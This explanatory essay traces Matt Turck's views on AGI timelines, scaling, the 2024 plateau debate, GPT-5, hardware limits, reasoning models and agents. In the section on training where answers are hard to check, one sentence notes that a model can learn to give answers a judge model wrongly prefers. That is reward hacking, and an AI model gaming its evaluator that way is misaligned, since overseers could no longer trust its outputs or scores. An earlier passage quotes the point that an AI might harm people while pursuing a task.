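# Matt Turck on AGI timelines, scaling and the claims of frontier AI labs

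## Who is Matt Turck, and what did he say about AGI before ChatGPT?

Matt Turck is a partner at FirstMark, a venture capital firm in New York, and a long-standing commentator on the data and artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Since 2018 he has written and spoken publicly about how close the field is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. He is an investor in AI companies, not a researcher, and has mostly treated the question as open. He gave no date for AGI in his long essay on the subject in April 2018, and in 2024 he was still asking whether progress would lead to AGI or level off short of it.

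Turck's career in AI began on the business side. According to his FirstMark profile, *Matt Turck*, he co-founded TripleHop Technologies, a startup that sold AI search software to companies. He became an executive at Oracle after it bought TripleHop. He later helped start Bloomberg Ventures, the venture arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, before joining FirstMark, where he invests in business software. He also runs Data Driven NYC, a regular meetup where founders present their products.

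### The landscape and the podcast

Turck's best-known publication is the MAD (machine learning, AI and data) landscape, a map of company logos grouped by what each company does, with a long essay attached. In *A chart of the big data ecosystem*, Turck (2012) credited the idea for the first version to his colleague Shivon Zilis, who liked a similar chart of the advertising industry. They planned it as an internal exercise to check that they understood the market, then decided it would be fun to publish it and see what people thought.

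The 2012 chart had 139 logos. Two years later, *Big Data Landscape, v 3.0, analyzed* (Piatetsky, 2014) counted 358 companies, only 16 of which had reached an "exit", usually a sale or a stock market listing. Turck and Wu (2021), in *Red Hot*, adopted the name MAD for the eighth edition as a joke about how crowded the chart had become. *Full Steam Ahead* (Turck, 2024) reported 2,011 logos, up from 1,416 the year before, and attributed the increase to two waves of startup funding, one in data infrastructure and one in AI, with few mergers. Turck and Kabeer (2025), in *Bubble and Build*, then cut the map to about 1,150 logos to keep it legible. The industry had not shrunk, so the logo count is at best a rough guide to the number of companies.

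Turck's other regular outlet is *The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck*, an interview series with episodes that mostly run about an hour. Guests in early 2026 included Mostafa Dehghani, a Google DeepMind researcher, on AI that helps build AI, and the technology analyst Benedict Evans, on whether OpenAI has any lasting advantage over its rivals. Turck does not necessarily share his guests' opinions.

### What the terms mean

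AGI has no agreed definition. In 2018, Turck described it as generalized AI that can "truly think like a human", perhaps at a superhuman level. The AI researcher Alex Irpan, in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), defined it as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. He preferred this definition because it focuses on what would change society most, regardless of how the system works inside. A system that did nearly every paid job using methods unlike human thought would meet Irpan's definition but might not meet Turck's.

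Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. Their best-known products use large language models, which are neural networks that process and produce text. Neural networks are programs loosely inspired by the brain, with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage in making such a model. Cowen (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Is the Hope 2020 Needs* that OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it released that year, on uncategorized writing from the internet, and that the model basically guesses what text ought to come next. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the next word in the document is already the right answer. Language models pick up grammar, meaning and basic facts about the world in the process, according to a 2021 report from Stanford University's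 AI100 project.

Scaling means improving models with more computing power, more data and larger networks. According to S&P Global, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, more than a hundredfold increase in about a year. Turck wrote about AGI before either model existed.

### The 2018 essay

Turck (2018) opened *Frontier AI* by contrasting his working life with a new documentary, *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which Elon Musk had just helped to stream for free. The documentary presented AI as a new form of life about to wrap itself around humanity. Turck wrote that the founders he met every day were finding it very hard to build an AI product for even one specific problem, with excellent engineers and millions of dollars. Recent deaths involving self-driving cars showed how far "narrow" AI, the kind built for a single job, was from working where it had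 to be right every time.

He did not think his own experience settled the matter. He pointed out that exponential technologies seem far off until they suddenly arrive. An investor who sees only today's products could easily miss the change. So he looked at research, partly through a small workshop at New York University on computation in brains and machines, and wrote up his notes for a general audience.

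Much of what he found pointed to acceleration. AI startups had reportedly raised $15.2 billion in venture capital in 2017. NIPS, once an obscure technical conference, had drawn 8,000 people that year. Research had also moved into large internet companies, which could pay millions for a top researcher and had data and computing power that universities lacked. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, already had 700 people. He wrote that many of these corporate labs were pursuing AGI "explicitly or implicitly".

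His most concrete evidence was the drop in training time on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. The team that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, which set off the deep learning boom, needed five to six days to train its network on two graphics chips. By the time of the essay, a Japanese company had cut ImageNet training to 15 minutes.

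| Team | Chips | Training time | Chips × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 contest winners | 2 | 5 to 6 days | 240 to 288 |
| Facebook, 2017 | 256 | 1 hour | 256 |
| Preferred Networks, a few months later | 1,024 | 15 minutes | 256 |

The last column is simple multiplication and does not come from Turck. It suggests that the number of chip-hours hardly changed, which he did not spell out. The comparison is loose, since the later chips were more powerful and the later networks took more computation to train. Still, much of the achievement was that engineers had learned to split one training job across hundreds of chips. Later models depended on that skill, because nobody could train one the size of GPT-3 on two chips in any reasonable time. But a faster run on a fixed photo-sorting task is weak evidence about AGI, and Turck concluded from it only that more computing power would let researchers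 train on more data and try out ideas faster.

Turck came closest to the scaling argument when he passed on a point from OpenAI, which he introduced as Elon Musk's nonprofit research lab. The point was that AI had already surprised everyone on the fairly modest hardware of five years earlier, so no one could tell what it would do with far more.

### The case for doubt

But Turck reported that some of the field's leading figures wondered whether deep learning was reaching its limits. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which developers train by back-propagation, a procedure that works backward from the network's errors to adjust its parameters. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the procedure, had questioned it at a conference in September 2017 and suggested starting over. In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published ten concerns about deep learning and argued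 that reaching AGI would require other techniques alongside it.

Developers still train large language models by back-propagation, so the field has advanced a long way without the fresh start that Hinton proposed. Marcus's claim is harder to judge, because labs have since added a good deal to the basic method, including trial-and-error training and the use of outside tools. People can reasonably disagree about whether these additions supplement deep learning or are more of it.

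Turck saw the same tension in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from nothing but the rules. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and training makes the moves that lead to rewards more likely. AlphaZero played chess at a master level after four hours, and within 24 hours it could beat the best existing program in each game. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called its style "alien" because it sometimes won through sacrifices that made no sense to people. Turck found AlphaZero unnerving to watch, and close to looking like a form of intelligence.

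He heard researchers object that this was brute force. DeepMind had used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips and 64 of the second generation to train the program. It also did not understand that it was playing a game, or what a game is, and could do nothing outside the rules it had been given.

The complaints about understanding and hardware are separate, and only the first really bears on generality. A program that can play only three board games is narrow no matter how little computing power it uses. Heavy use of chips counts against a result only if chips are going to stay scarce, and Turck had just spent several paragraphs explaining that they were not. He included both observations in the same essay without addressing the conflict between them.

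He also covered methods that researchers hoped would overcome these limits. He wrote that the research community now seemed to agree that AGI would require more unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabeled data. His main example was the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones, so that each improves in response to the other. He also discussed transfer learning, where training a model on one task gives it a head start on another. Hassabis had called it the key to general intelligence, but in practice it worked well only between closely related tasks. Turck devoted a section to neuroscience, particularly the attempt by Josh Tenenbaum of MIT to model how infants learn intuitive physics and psychology. He expected that work to require a lot of patience before industry could use it.

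### His conclusion, and the harms that did not depend on it

Turck answered his own question by saying that the trends were contradictory. The pace was dizzying, with most of the developments he had described less than a year old. Yet the researchers pursuing AGI went out of their way to stress how far off it was. He suspected they might fear that hype would end in disappointment and another "AI winter", a period when money and interest dry up. If he was right, their caution was weaker evidence that AGI was far off than it looked, since some of it was meant to manage expectations. He did not take the thought any further. He also gave no date or probability, so his essay can't be checked against later events the way Irpan's forecast from two years later can. Irpan gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045.

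Turck was firmer about the harm AI could do. He said AI was getting much more powerful whether or not AGI was near, and he thought it legitimate to worry about that power in the wrong hands, "human or artificial". He repeated a point Musk makes in the documentary, that an AI would not need to hate people to hurt them, because it might run them over while pursuing some task, the way a car hits an animal on the road. He also listed nearer dangers, including large job losses, for example in back offices and trucking, and a distorted sense of reality once anyone could fake video and audio. Three years later, Turck and Wu listed hate speech, false narratives from states and fake pornography among the dangers of synthetic media. The same passage described a celebrity video campaign by Synthesia, a company in FirstMark's portfolio.

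### How the essay looks now

Turck was right to emphasize computing power and learning without labels, the two things that pre-training a large language model most depends on. He was less successful in choosing particular methods. His main example of unlabeled learning was a technique for generating images, and the neuroscience he devoted a section of the essay to has so far mattered much less to the leading models.

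The essay's large omission is language. Turck mentioned "some language problems" at the end of a list of things deep learning did well, but he did not discuss large language models. He mentioned neural attention models, which let a network weigh the relevance of different parts of its input, only once, in a list of other methods between capsule networks and one-shot learning. Attention is the core of the transformer, which Google had introduced in 2017, the year before the essay, and which GPT-3 and its successors use.

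In April 2018, few people outside the specialty would have picked that item from the list, though it was possible to foresee its importance. According to *Biggest AI Stories of 2019*, a review of the year from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the DeepMind researcher Sebastian Ruder predicted in July 2018 that pre-training would transform language processing, and that breakthroughs there would change AI as a whole. He made this prediction three months after Turck's essay and some months before Google's language model BERT provided evidence for it.

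Turck caught up in the next year's landscape (Turck, 2019), which linked back to the essay and put language first among the developments since. Transfer learning, which he had described as mostly hard to get working, had brought major improvements in language processing, and he singled out BERT as the most important example. He described the technique as training a model on a large amount of data and then adapting it to a specific problem, which is a fair account of pre-training.

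But he did not connect this to AGI. In February 2021, BigDATAwire's *One Model to Rule Them All* (2021) reported that analysts at the research firm Forrester thought GPT-3 and similar models brought the world a step closer to AGI. When Turck and Wu covered GPT-3 later that year, they filed it under "AI content generation". They noted that developers had built more than 300 applications on it, producing 4.5 billion words a day, but they did not mention AGI in their account of machine learning trends. They thought there had been slightly less AI hype that year because people were talking less about futuristic uses such as self-driving cars.

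The term AGI appeared on the map itself only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Turck (2023) renamed the box for general-purpose AI companies "Horizontal AI / AGI" because many of the new research outfits openly said AGI was their ultimate goal. He dropped that label in the next edition, in 2024, and split the box into commercial and nonprofit AI research while Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were feuding in public.

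## Did he expect scaling to reach AGI or a plateau?

Turck has never committed to either outcome. He came closest in 2024, when he set out the case for a plateau, meaning a lasting slowdown short of AGI, but left the question open. He had hardly raised the question in 2023.

Turck (2023) wrote *MAD 2023, Part IV* about three months after ChatGPT came out. He began by asking whether generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and code, was a breakthrough of the kind that comes every few decades or just the continuation of years of work. He also asked whether it was the start of a true exponential acceleration or of a hype cycle and a small financing bubble. He answered yes to everything. Most of that is coherent, since a breakthrough can grow out of old work and investors can overpay for a technology that is improving fast. But the answer doesn't help predict how capable the models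 will become, because an exponential and a hype cycle can look alike for the first few years.

That year's map had a box with AGI in its name, but the term does not appear in Part IV. Turck came closest to it when he described the experience of using ChatGPT, which he said felt like a "general purpose intelligence" compared with single-purpose tools such as voice assistants and face recognition. He wrote only one sentence on scaling. After explaining that the transformer lets a single design handle text, images and sound, he said the big change had been the ability to "massively scale those models". He did not say how far this could go. He wrote much more about the backlash, and thought the biggest problem with the technology was perhaps that it was often wrong.

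He also wrote that people expected GPT-4 "sometime in 2024". OpenAI released it in March 2023, within weeks of the essay. Turck's own site and VentureBeat's reprint both say 2024, so it wasn't an editor's mistake, but it may be a typo for 2023.

### The 2024 question

A year later Turck gave one of his 24 themes the title "Is Generative AI heading towards AGI, or towards a plateau?" He called the question almost sacrilegious, given how many impressive products were coming out every week. He then gave two arguments for a plateau:

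- Building large general-purpose models is a brute-force exercise, and developers will run out of computing power and data to feed them.
- Even if they don't run out, the path to AGI is reasoning, and language models can't reason.

Either argument would be enough if it were true. Turck did not endorse them, and he spent most of his effort on the first.

His evidence on computing power came from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. Nvidia had just announced its Blackwell system, which it said could deploy a model with 27 trillion parameters, about 16 times the 1.7 trillion that GPT-4 reportedly had. Turck took this as a sign that the limit on computing power was moving further away every day.

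Turck found data harder to judge. Developers might run out of text they could legally use, which was why OpenAI was signing licensing deals, or they might run out of text altogether. He thought nobody could easily tell how close either limit was. He noted a lot of work on synthetic data, which models generate for training other models. He also cited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought that reaching the next level would probably require models to learn from much richer video, which they could not yet do.

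He remarked that the industry had been having more or less the same discussion in 2018, and that the main change since then was far more data and computing power. He seems to have meant this to support the doubters, but it also counts against them. If more data and computing power account for most of the difference between the AI of 2018 and GPT-4, then scaling had achieved a great deal, and the doubters of 2018 had underrated it.

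### Did computing power and data run out?

Nvidia's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia sells the hardware and is describing what it can hold. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running commentary on AI and its hardware, Nesov didn't expect flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters until around the end of 2026. He thought Google's Ironwood chips would make them practical before Nvidia's systems did.

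The computation needed to train a model of a given design grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text. A model 16 times larger that trains on 16 times as much text therefore needs about 256 times the computation, though designs that use only some of their parameters at a time need less. Turck did not make this calculation, but it shows why his two resources, data and computing power, are hard to treat separately. A lab that finds more data also needs the computing power to train on it.

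*Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* relays a report from The Information, a technology news site, about a model that OpenAI called Orion and later released as GPT-4.5. OpenAI employees and other researchers told the site that companies were running out of high-quality data and that synthetic data was making Orion too similar to older models.

A year after that report, Turck interviewed Sebastian Borgeaud, who helped lead pre-training for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. According to the episode notes on the podcast directory CastFox, Borgeaud described a shift from an era of "infinite data" to one in which data is limited, so choosing and measuring it matters as much as its volume. He thought scaling was continuing, though the regular relationship between a model's resources and its performance was evolving. Because Borgeaud has an interest in saying that his line of work has a future,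 his admission that data is limited is more convincing. It suggests that the shortage Turck asked about was real but did not stop progress.

### GPT-5 as the bellwether

Turck wrote that people would widely treat the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as "a bellwether of the overall pace of progress in AI". This was a very good prediction about opinion. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Goldman (2025) wrote in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that it "landed with a thud" and was among the biggest reasons technology executives were talking less about AGI.

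Marcus, in *GPT-5 hot take*, wrote that GPT-5 was not the huge leap people had long expected and that AGI by 2027 looked less likely by the day. Marcus had doubted deep learning for years, but people with less at stake were also unimpressed. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, reported that the testers he trusted, including a professional mathematician who noticed no real gain in math, saw an incremental improvement. Within days, The Conversation ran a headline that was almost word for word Turck's question, *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* (2025). Wiblin (2026) describes a wider swing in which predicted timelines to transformative AI shortened sharply in early 2025 and then, in the second half of the year, grew longer than they had been before.

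GPT-5 was much less useful as a measurement of progress. Some of the disappointment came from a botched launch. GPT-5 was a family of models with a router, software that decides which model answers each request. The router broke for part of the first day, and Sam Altman conceded that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). A working router did not fully solve the problem. The business school professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quoted a day later, pointed out that a user who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst.

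People also judged GPT-5 against the wrong baseline. Turck had proposed comparing it with GPT-4, but by August 2025 users were comparing it with models only a few months old. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* makes something close to Turck's comparison. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of hard math problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% in 2024, while OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro. The math comparison slightly favors GPT-5, since Pro is its most expensive version. The gains are still enormous, but the public hardly noticed them because they came in small steps.

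The more serious problem is that OpenAI had not scaled up training compute, the thing in dispute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably used less computing power than GPT-4.5's. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that trend would have taken 10^27 arithmetic operations for pre-training, or about 30 million years on a standard laptop.

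OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models through post-training, the stages after pre-training that shape how a model behaves. Until then, most labs had used about 100 times more computing power for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could match its overall performance with the same $2 million of post-training and only $20 million of pre-training.

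Epoch AI presents these as rough estimates, but they explain why OpenAI would choose a smaller model. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to the larger model too, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and Anthropic was already ahead at coding.

So GPT-5's performance, good or bad, could not show whether bigger pre-training runs still improved models. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-5*, complained that people were judging the model as though OpenAI had scaled up its computing power. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* similarly concludes that GPT-5 can be a modest step without AI progress having stalled. The name was also a business decision. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at a GPT-5. If OpenAI had been happier with it, the model Turck treated as a bellwether would have been a scaled-up one.

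GPT-4.5 is the better test of the resource argument, since it used about ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow predicted the improvement by extending the trend across eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so most of the difference between them should reflect scale rather than better methods. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. Eight models from one company are limited evidence for judging another company's model, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training had stopped working.

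It had become poor value for money, though. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. The blogger gleech infers that the labs lacked the resources to scale pre-training and reinforcement learning at the same time. If that's right, resources did limit progress, but by forcing labs to choose between the two rather than by running out.

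By November 2025 Turck was questioning the claim that AI progress was slowing. In notes carried by CastFox, he contrasted the talk of pre-training hitting a wall with a "wild couple of weeks" of new models. His guest was Łukasz Kaiser of OpenAI, a co-inventor of the transformer. By Turck's account, Kaiser said that pre-training was "very much alive" and that progress still looked like a smooth exponential from inside the labs. Kaiser could see unreleased work, but as an OpenAI employee he also had a reason to speak well of the company.

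Outside measurements support Turck on the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It dates the change to April 2024, within weeks of Turck's plateau essay. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures and checked which curve best predicted results it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

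The plateau Turck asked about in 2024 did not arrive, largely because the labs worked on the weakness his second argument had pointed out. His first argument was partly right, because brute force alone was no longer the best way to spend money.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Turck returned to the resource argument in January 2026 with two guests who had written opposing essays. In the notes on CastFox, he asked whether AGI would happen soon "or are we running into a wall?" He had both guests define AGI before they argued, and he did not pick a winner in the notes.

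Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for his work on quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) recalls that he left the field in 2024 partly because efficiency research was running into diminishing returns. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, from December 2025, had made a much broader version of that claim.

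Dettmers starts from the fact that a chip has to both calculate and move data to where the calculation happens. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient but help much less with moving data, because he estimates that the resources needed to move it grow roughly with the square of the distance. Among a chip's caches, the small memories next to its processing units, the larger ones are slower than the smallest even though they use the same technology, because the data has further to travel. Engineers could easily build a chip with far more raw calculating power, but its memory could not supply data fast enough to use it.

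Dettmers also argues that steady improvement in AI takes exponentially growing resources. For years chips improved exponentially too, so the real cost of progress rose only slowly. He thinks chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that the gains since then came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and calculation with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. With those used up, each further step costs much more than the last. He accepts that scaling improves models but expects it to become physically infeasible after "maybe one, maybe two more years".

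The computer architect John Hennessy raises the same general concern. His lecture slides from 2026 show demand for computation growing faster than hardware improves, which leaves developers to use more chips and train for longer. But the step from there to "AGI will not happen" is weak, because it also requires better methods to run out. Dettmers argues that they will, because the transformer is already close to the physical optimum. Yet the switch to reasoning models had just cut the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold without any new chip. Dettmers could reply that this was another one-time gain, and Epoch AI partly agrees, since it expected the rapid growth in post-training to last little more than a year.

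Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the AI computing company Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his essay. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and chips answering users often use less than 10%. Fu also calls today's models lagging indicators because developers trained them on older hardware, and results from the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips had yet to appear. This is a good answer to Dettmers's complaint that scaling brought little in 2025, because that year's models could not reflect chips that had barely come into use.

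The figure for wasted capacity is weaker evidence. Using 100% of capacity instead of 20% would yield five times as much computation, but each new GPT generation used to take 100 times as much as the last. Some of the capacity is probably wasted because chips sit idle while they wait for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. Both men cite 4-bit calculation, which Fu counts as room for growth and Dettmers as the last in a series of techniques that are now exhausted. They disagree about how much of the idle capacity software can recover and whether engineers will keep finding new techniques.

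Later evidence on that point somewhat favors Fu's view. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic in November 2026 on its "compute multipliers", which the company says build on one another. If they do, the total gain could be well over fivefold, because a better training method reduces the calculations needed as well as those wasted. Anthropic was describing its own competitive advantage, so it had a strong incentive to make the effect sound large. The acceleration that Epoch AI reported in April 2026 is also evidence against an imminent plateau, but it doesn't refute Dettmers, whose two-year window runs to the end of 2027.

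The dispute is partly about the definition of AGI. Dettmers insists that true AGI must also do physical work, and much of his pessimism concerns robots, which need training data that is very expensive to collect. Someone who defines AGI as intellectual work alone can accept all of that and still expect AGI to arrive. The guests were closer on practical matters. According to the chapter list on CastFox, they came to agree that AI's impact comes from its usefulness and its spread through the economy.

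## What did reasoning models and agents change in his view?

Reasoning models and agents made Turck more confident about what AI can already do, but he still put no date on AGI. In 2024 he was unsure how much progress AI had made in reasoning. He also thought most of the excitement about agents (AI systems that use tools and take a series of actions to finish a task) had come too early. About a year and a half later he wrote that AI was doing real work, and he attributed much of this to reasoning models.

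### His doubts in 2024

Turck wrote in 2024 that progress in reasoning was "less clear" than the obvious growth in data and computing power. He named AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program for olympiad-style geometry problems, as an exception and called it an important milestone. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a conventional program that applies rules of logic. The language model suggests a new point or line to add to the diagram, and the engine works out what follows. If that doesn't complete the proof, the language model suggests another.

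His example, AlphaGeometry, fit the argument he was reporting, that language models can't reason. Its language model suggests ideas and a separate program does the deduction, so a skeptic could admire the system and still think that language models alone were a dead end.

He was more enthusiastic about agents. He called them the "holy grail of automation", because a user would type a request and the software would carry it out, such as booking a trip or running a whole sales campaign. But he had seen the AI world get wildly excited every few months about a new product, such as BabyAGI in 2023 and then Devin, an "AI software engineer". He thought generative AI was still too brittle and unpredictable to act on people's behalf, and that it needed more memory. He expected agents to be a particularly exciting area "in the next year or two", but thought the idea that one AI might run a whole company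 through agents and replace its business software was still some way off.

Turck and Kabeer wrote in October 2025 that AI had shifted that year from chatbots to "systems that actually do work". They described agents with tools and memory, connected to a company's data and powered by reasoning models. They also added sections to their market map for agent platforms and for the tools developers use to build and run agents. The new sections are weak evidence that agents worked, since a section only requires companies to fill it, and Turck invests in such companies. The changes in the models are stronger evidence.

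### How a model learns to reason

Turck interviewed several people who build reasoning models. In the MAD Podcast episode *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research at OpenAI, described o1, the company's first reasoning model, as a technology demonstration that was good at puzzles. The big change in o3 was that it could use tools. He called GPT-5 roughly "o3.1", which fits the model's muted reception.

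Tworek said that pre-training and reinforcement learning were both essential. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, went through the steps in more detail in The MAD Podcast's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, released on May 21, 2026. The site thetranscriptdesk published a copyedited transcript under the same title, so the wording may differ slightly from what the two men said.

Dubois compared a pre-trained model to a library, which contains the answers but is less useful than an expert who has read the books. To make the model more like the expert, labs usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write ideal answers and the model learns to imitate them. A model can't become better than the people it copies through imitation alone.

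Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaZero, can take the model past that ceiling. The model attempts the same problem many times, and a checker marks which attempts succeeded. The checker only has to recognize a correct result, so nobody has to write out the correct reasoning. Checking is easy when a math problem has a known answer or a program has to pass a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

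Dubois said that developers of open models had largely settled on a simple version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It takes the reward for each attempt, subtracts the average for the group of attempts and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds 4 times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training pushes the model toward what it did in the successful attempts. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Labs start with imitation because a model that began from scratch would almost never find a right answer.

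The researcher Sebastian Raschka told Turck in January 2026 that GRPO takes less compute to scale than the older method of learning from human feedback, which needs extra models to estimate how good each answer is.

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it think for longer. Turck asked whether this extra test-time compute was all that separated GPT-5.5 Thinking from the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro, and Dubois said it basically was. The returns diminish, so doubling the compute may bring only a small gain. Dubois rarely uses Pro because he doesn't like waiting, but he knows mathematicians who leave it running for an hour or two. OpenAI therefore tries to get the same accuracy from less thinking. It trains models to choose a promising approach early, as an expert would, and to abandon a bad one sooner.

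Larger models help with this too, because they usually need fewer intermediate steps. Turck told Dubois that the idea of pre-training hitting a wall seemed to be "not the case at all in 2026", which is firmer than anything he wrote in 2024. Dubois admitted that he had believed in the wall himself about two years earlier. He changed his mind partly because Anthropic's high prices suggested to him that its strong models were also significantly larger. That is only an inference, since a company can also charge more because customers will pay it.

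### Can language models reason after all?

Turck asked Dubois whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities or just makes a model better at using the ones it has. Dubois said this was hard to answer scientifically. He said one could argue that everything is already latent in a model trained on the whole internet, but that models had clearly started doing new things, such as checking and trying to improve their own answers. Raschka thinks this training "unlocks" reasoning already present in the model.

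On either account, the argument Turck reported in 2024 was wrong about what language models could learn to do, though it described more accurately how most of them behaved at the time.

François Chollet, one of the best-known skeptics, created ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test for general intelligence, and he and Mike Knoop run a prize for solving them. In The MAD Podcast's *Chasing Real AGI* (April 2025), even Chollet joined Knoop in describing o3 as a step change in capabilities. They still thought that existing language models fell short on real tests of intelligence, and they had just launched a second version of the benchmark.

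The results in mathematics were cleaner. In February 2026 Turck interviewed Carina Hong, whose company Axiom Math built AxiomProver. The system had solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a very hard annual contest for undergraduates. AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean rejects any proof with a gap in it, even if the argument sounds right, so nobody has to trust the model.

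AxiomProver, like AlphaGeometry, pairs a model with a program that enforces logic. AlphaGeometry's engine carries out the deductions itself, but AxiomProver's model has to find the proof, which Lean mostly just checks. OpenAI's models work through problems in ordinary words, so they can do without a logic program. Turck had picked a good milestone in AlphaGeometry, but its hybrid design turned out to be only one way to get a machine to reason.

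A perfect Putnam score is strong evidence against the claim that AI built on language models can't reason. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, for a reason Dubois gave when Turck asked him about generalization. A competition problem contains everything the solver needs, often in five to fifteen lines, while a consultant or financial analyst first has to work out what the client wants and then find the information. Dubois said it was a common misconception that a model good at contests would be good at everything else. Hong and Turck also discussed AxiomProver's work on open research conjectures, which is better evidence of original reasoning because nobody knew the proofs beforehand. But much intellectual work doesn't start with a statement as precise as a conjecture.

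A lot depends on whether the training method works where answers are hard to check. Turck asked whether the rest of the economy would be as tractable as math and coding. Dubois thought it would, with two caveats. The people who build models use code every day and notice when it is wrong, but they know little about law or medicine. Some fields are also much easier to check than others. Models improved quickly at cybersecurity because a developer can immediately test whether a supposed vulnerability is real. Where no such test exists, a lab can train on judgments that one answer is better than another, or use a second model as the judge. These rewards are less reliable because a model can learn to give answers that the judge wrongly prefers.

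Turck quoted two GPT-5.5 scores on office work, 88.5% on OpenAI's internal investment banking tasks and 51.1% on the OfficeQA Pro benchmark. He described the first result as "automating" 88.5% of the tasks, which goes too far because OpenAI had already chosen the tasks and decided what counted as a good answer. In a bank, an employee would still have to define each task and find the roughly one in nine that the model got wrong. The gap between the two scores also suggests that a model's success depends heavily on which kinds of office work a test includes.

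### Why agents became useful

Turck began the Dubois interview by saying AI seemed to have taken "yet another step function in progress", especially in cybersecurity and in coding by agents, and asked whether progress was accelerating. Dubois said the underlying progress was fairly continuous, but users felt a jump because a tool is only worth using once it is reliable enough. He thought OpenAI's models had crossed that threshold around December 2025, when he felt staff could trust them with a significant part of their own work. He added that better models then sped up the work on the next ones.

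Steady improvement in an agent's accuracy at each step can feel like a jump in its ability to finish tasks. If the agent has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing is that chance raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
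| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any model. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% barely changes a 10-step task, but it turns a 100-step task from a probable failure into a probable success. Real agents can do better because they sometimes catch their own mistakes. In The MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025), Sholto Douglas of Anthropic credited self-correction and memory systems with keeping agents on track through 30-hour coding sessions.

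Labs have therefore fixed much of the brittleness that Turck complained about in 2024. They have made less progress on memory. When Turck introduced Dubois, he called continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its release, one of the big unsolved problems in AI. Dubois explained that a model is arguably more useful than most new employees on its first day at a company, but its usefulness then stays roughly flat, while a person's rises as they learn how the company works.

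The "memory" in the 2025 landscape is usually software around the model that saves notes and feeds them back in later, while the model itself doesn't change. That is enough for many products, but the lack of learning is a serious gap in any system supposed to do the full range of a person's intellectual work, since people learn most jobs by doing them.

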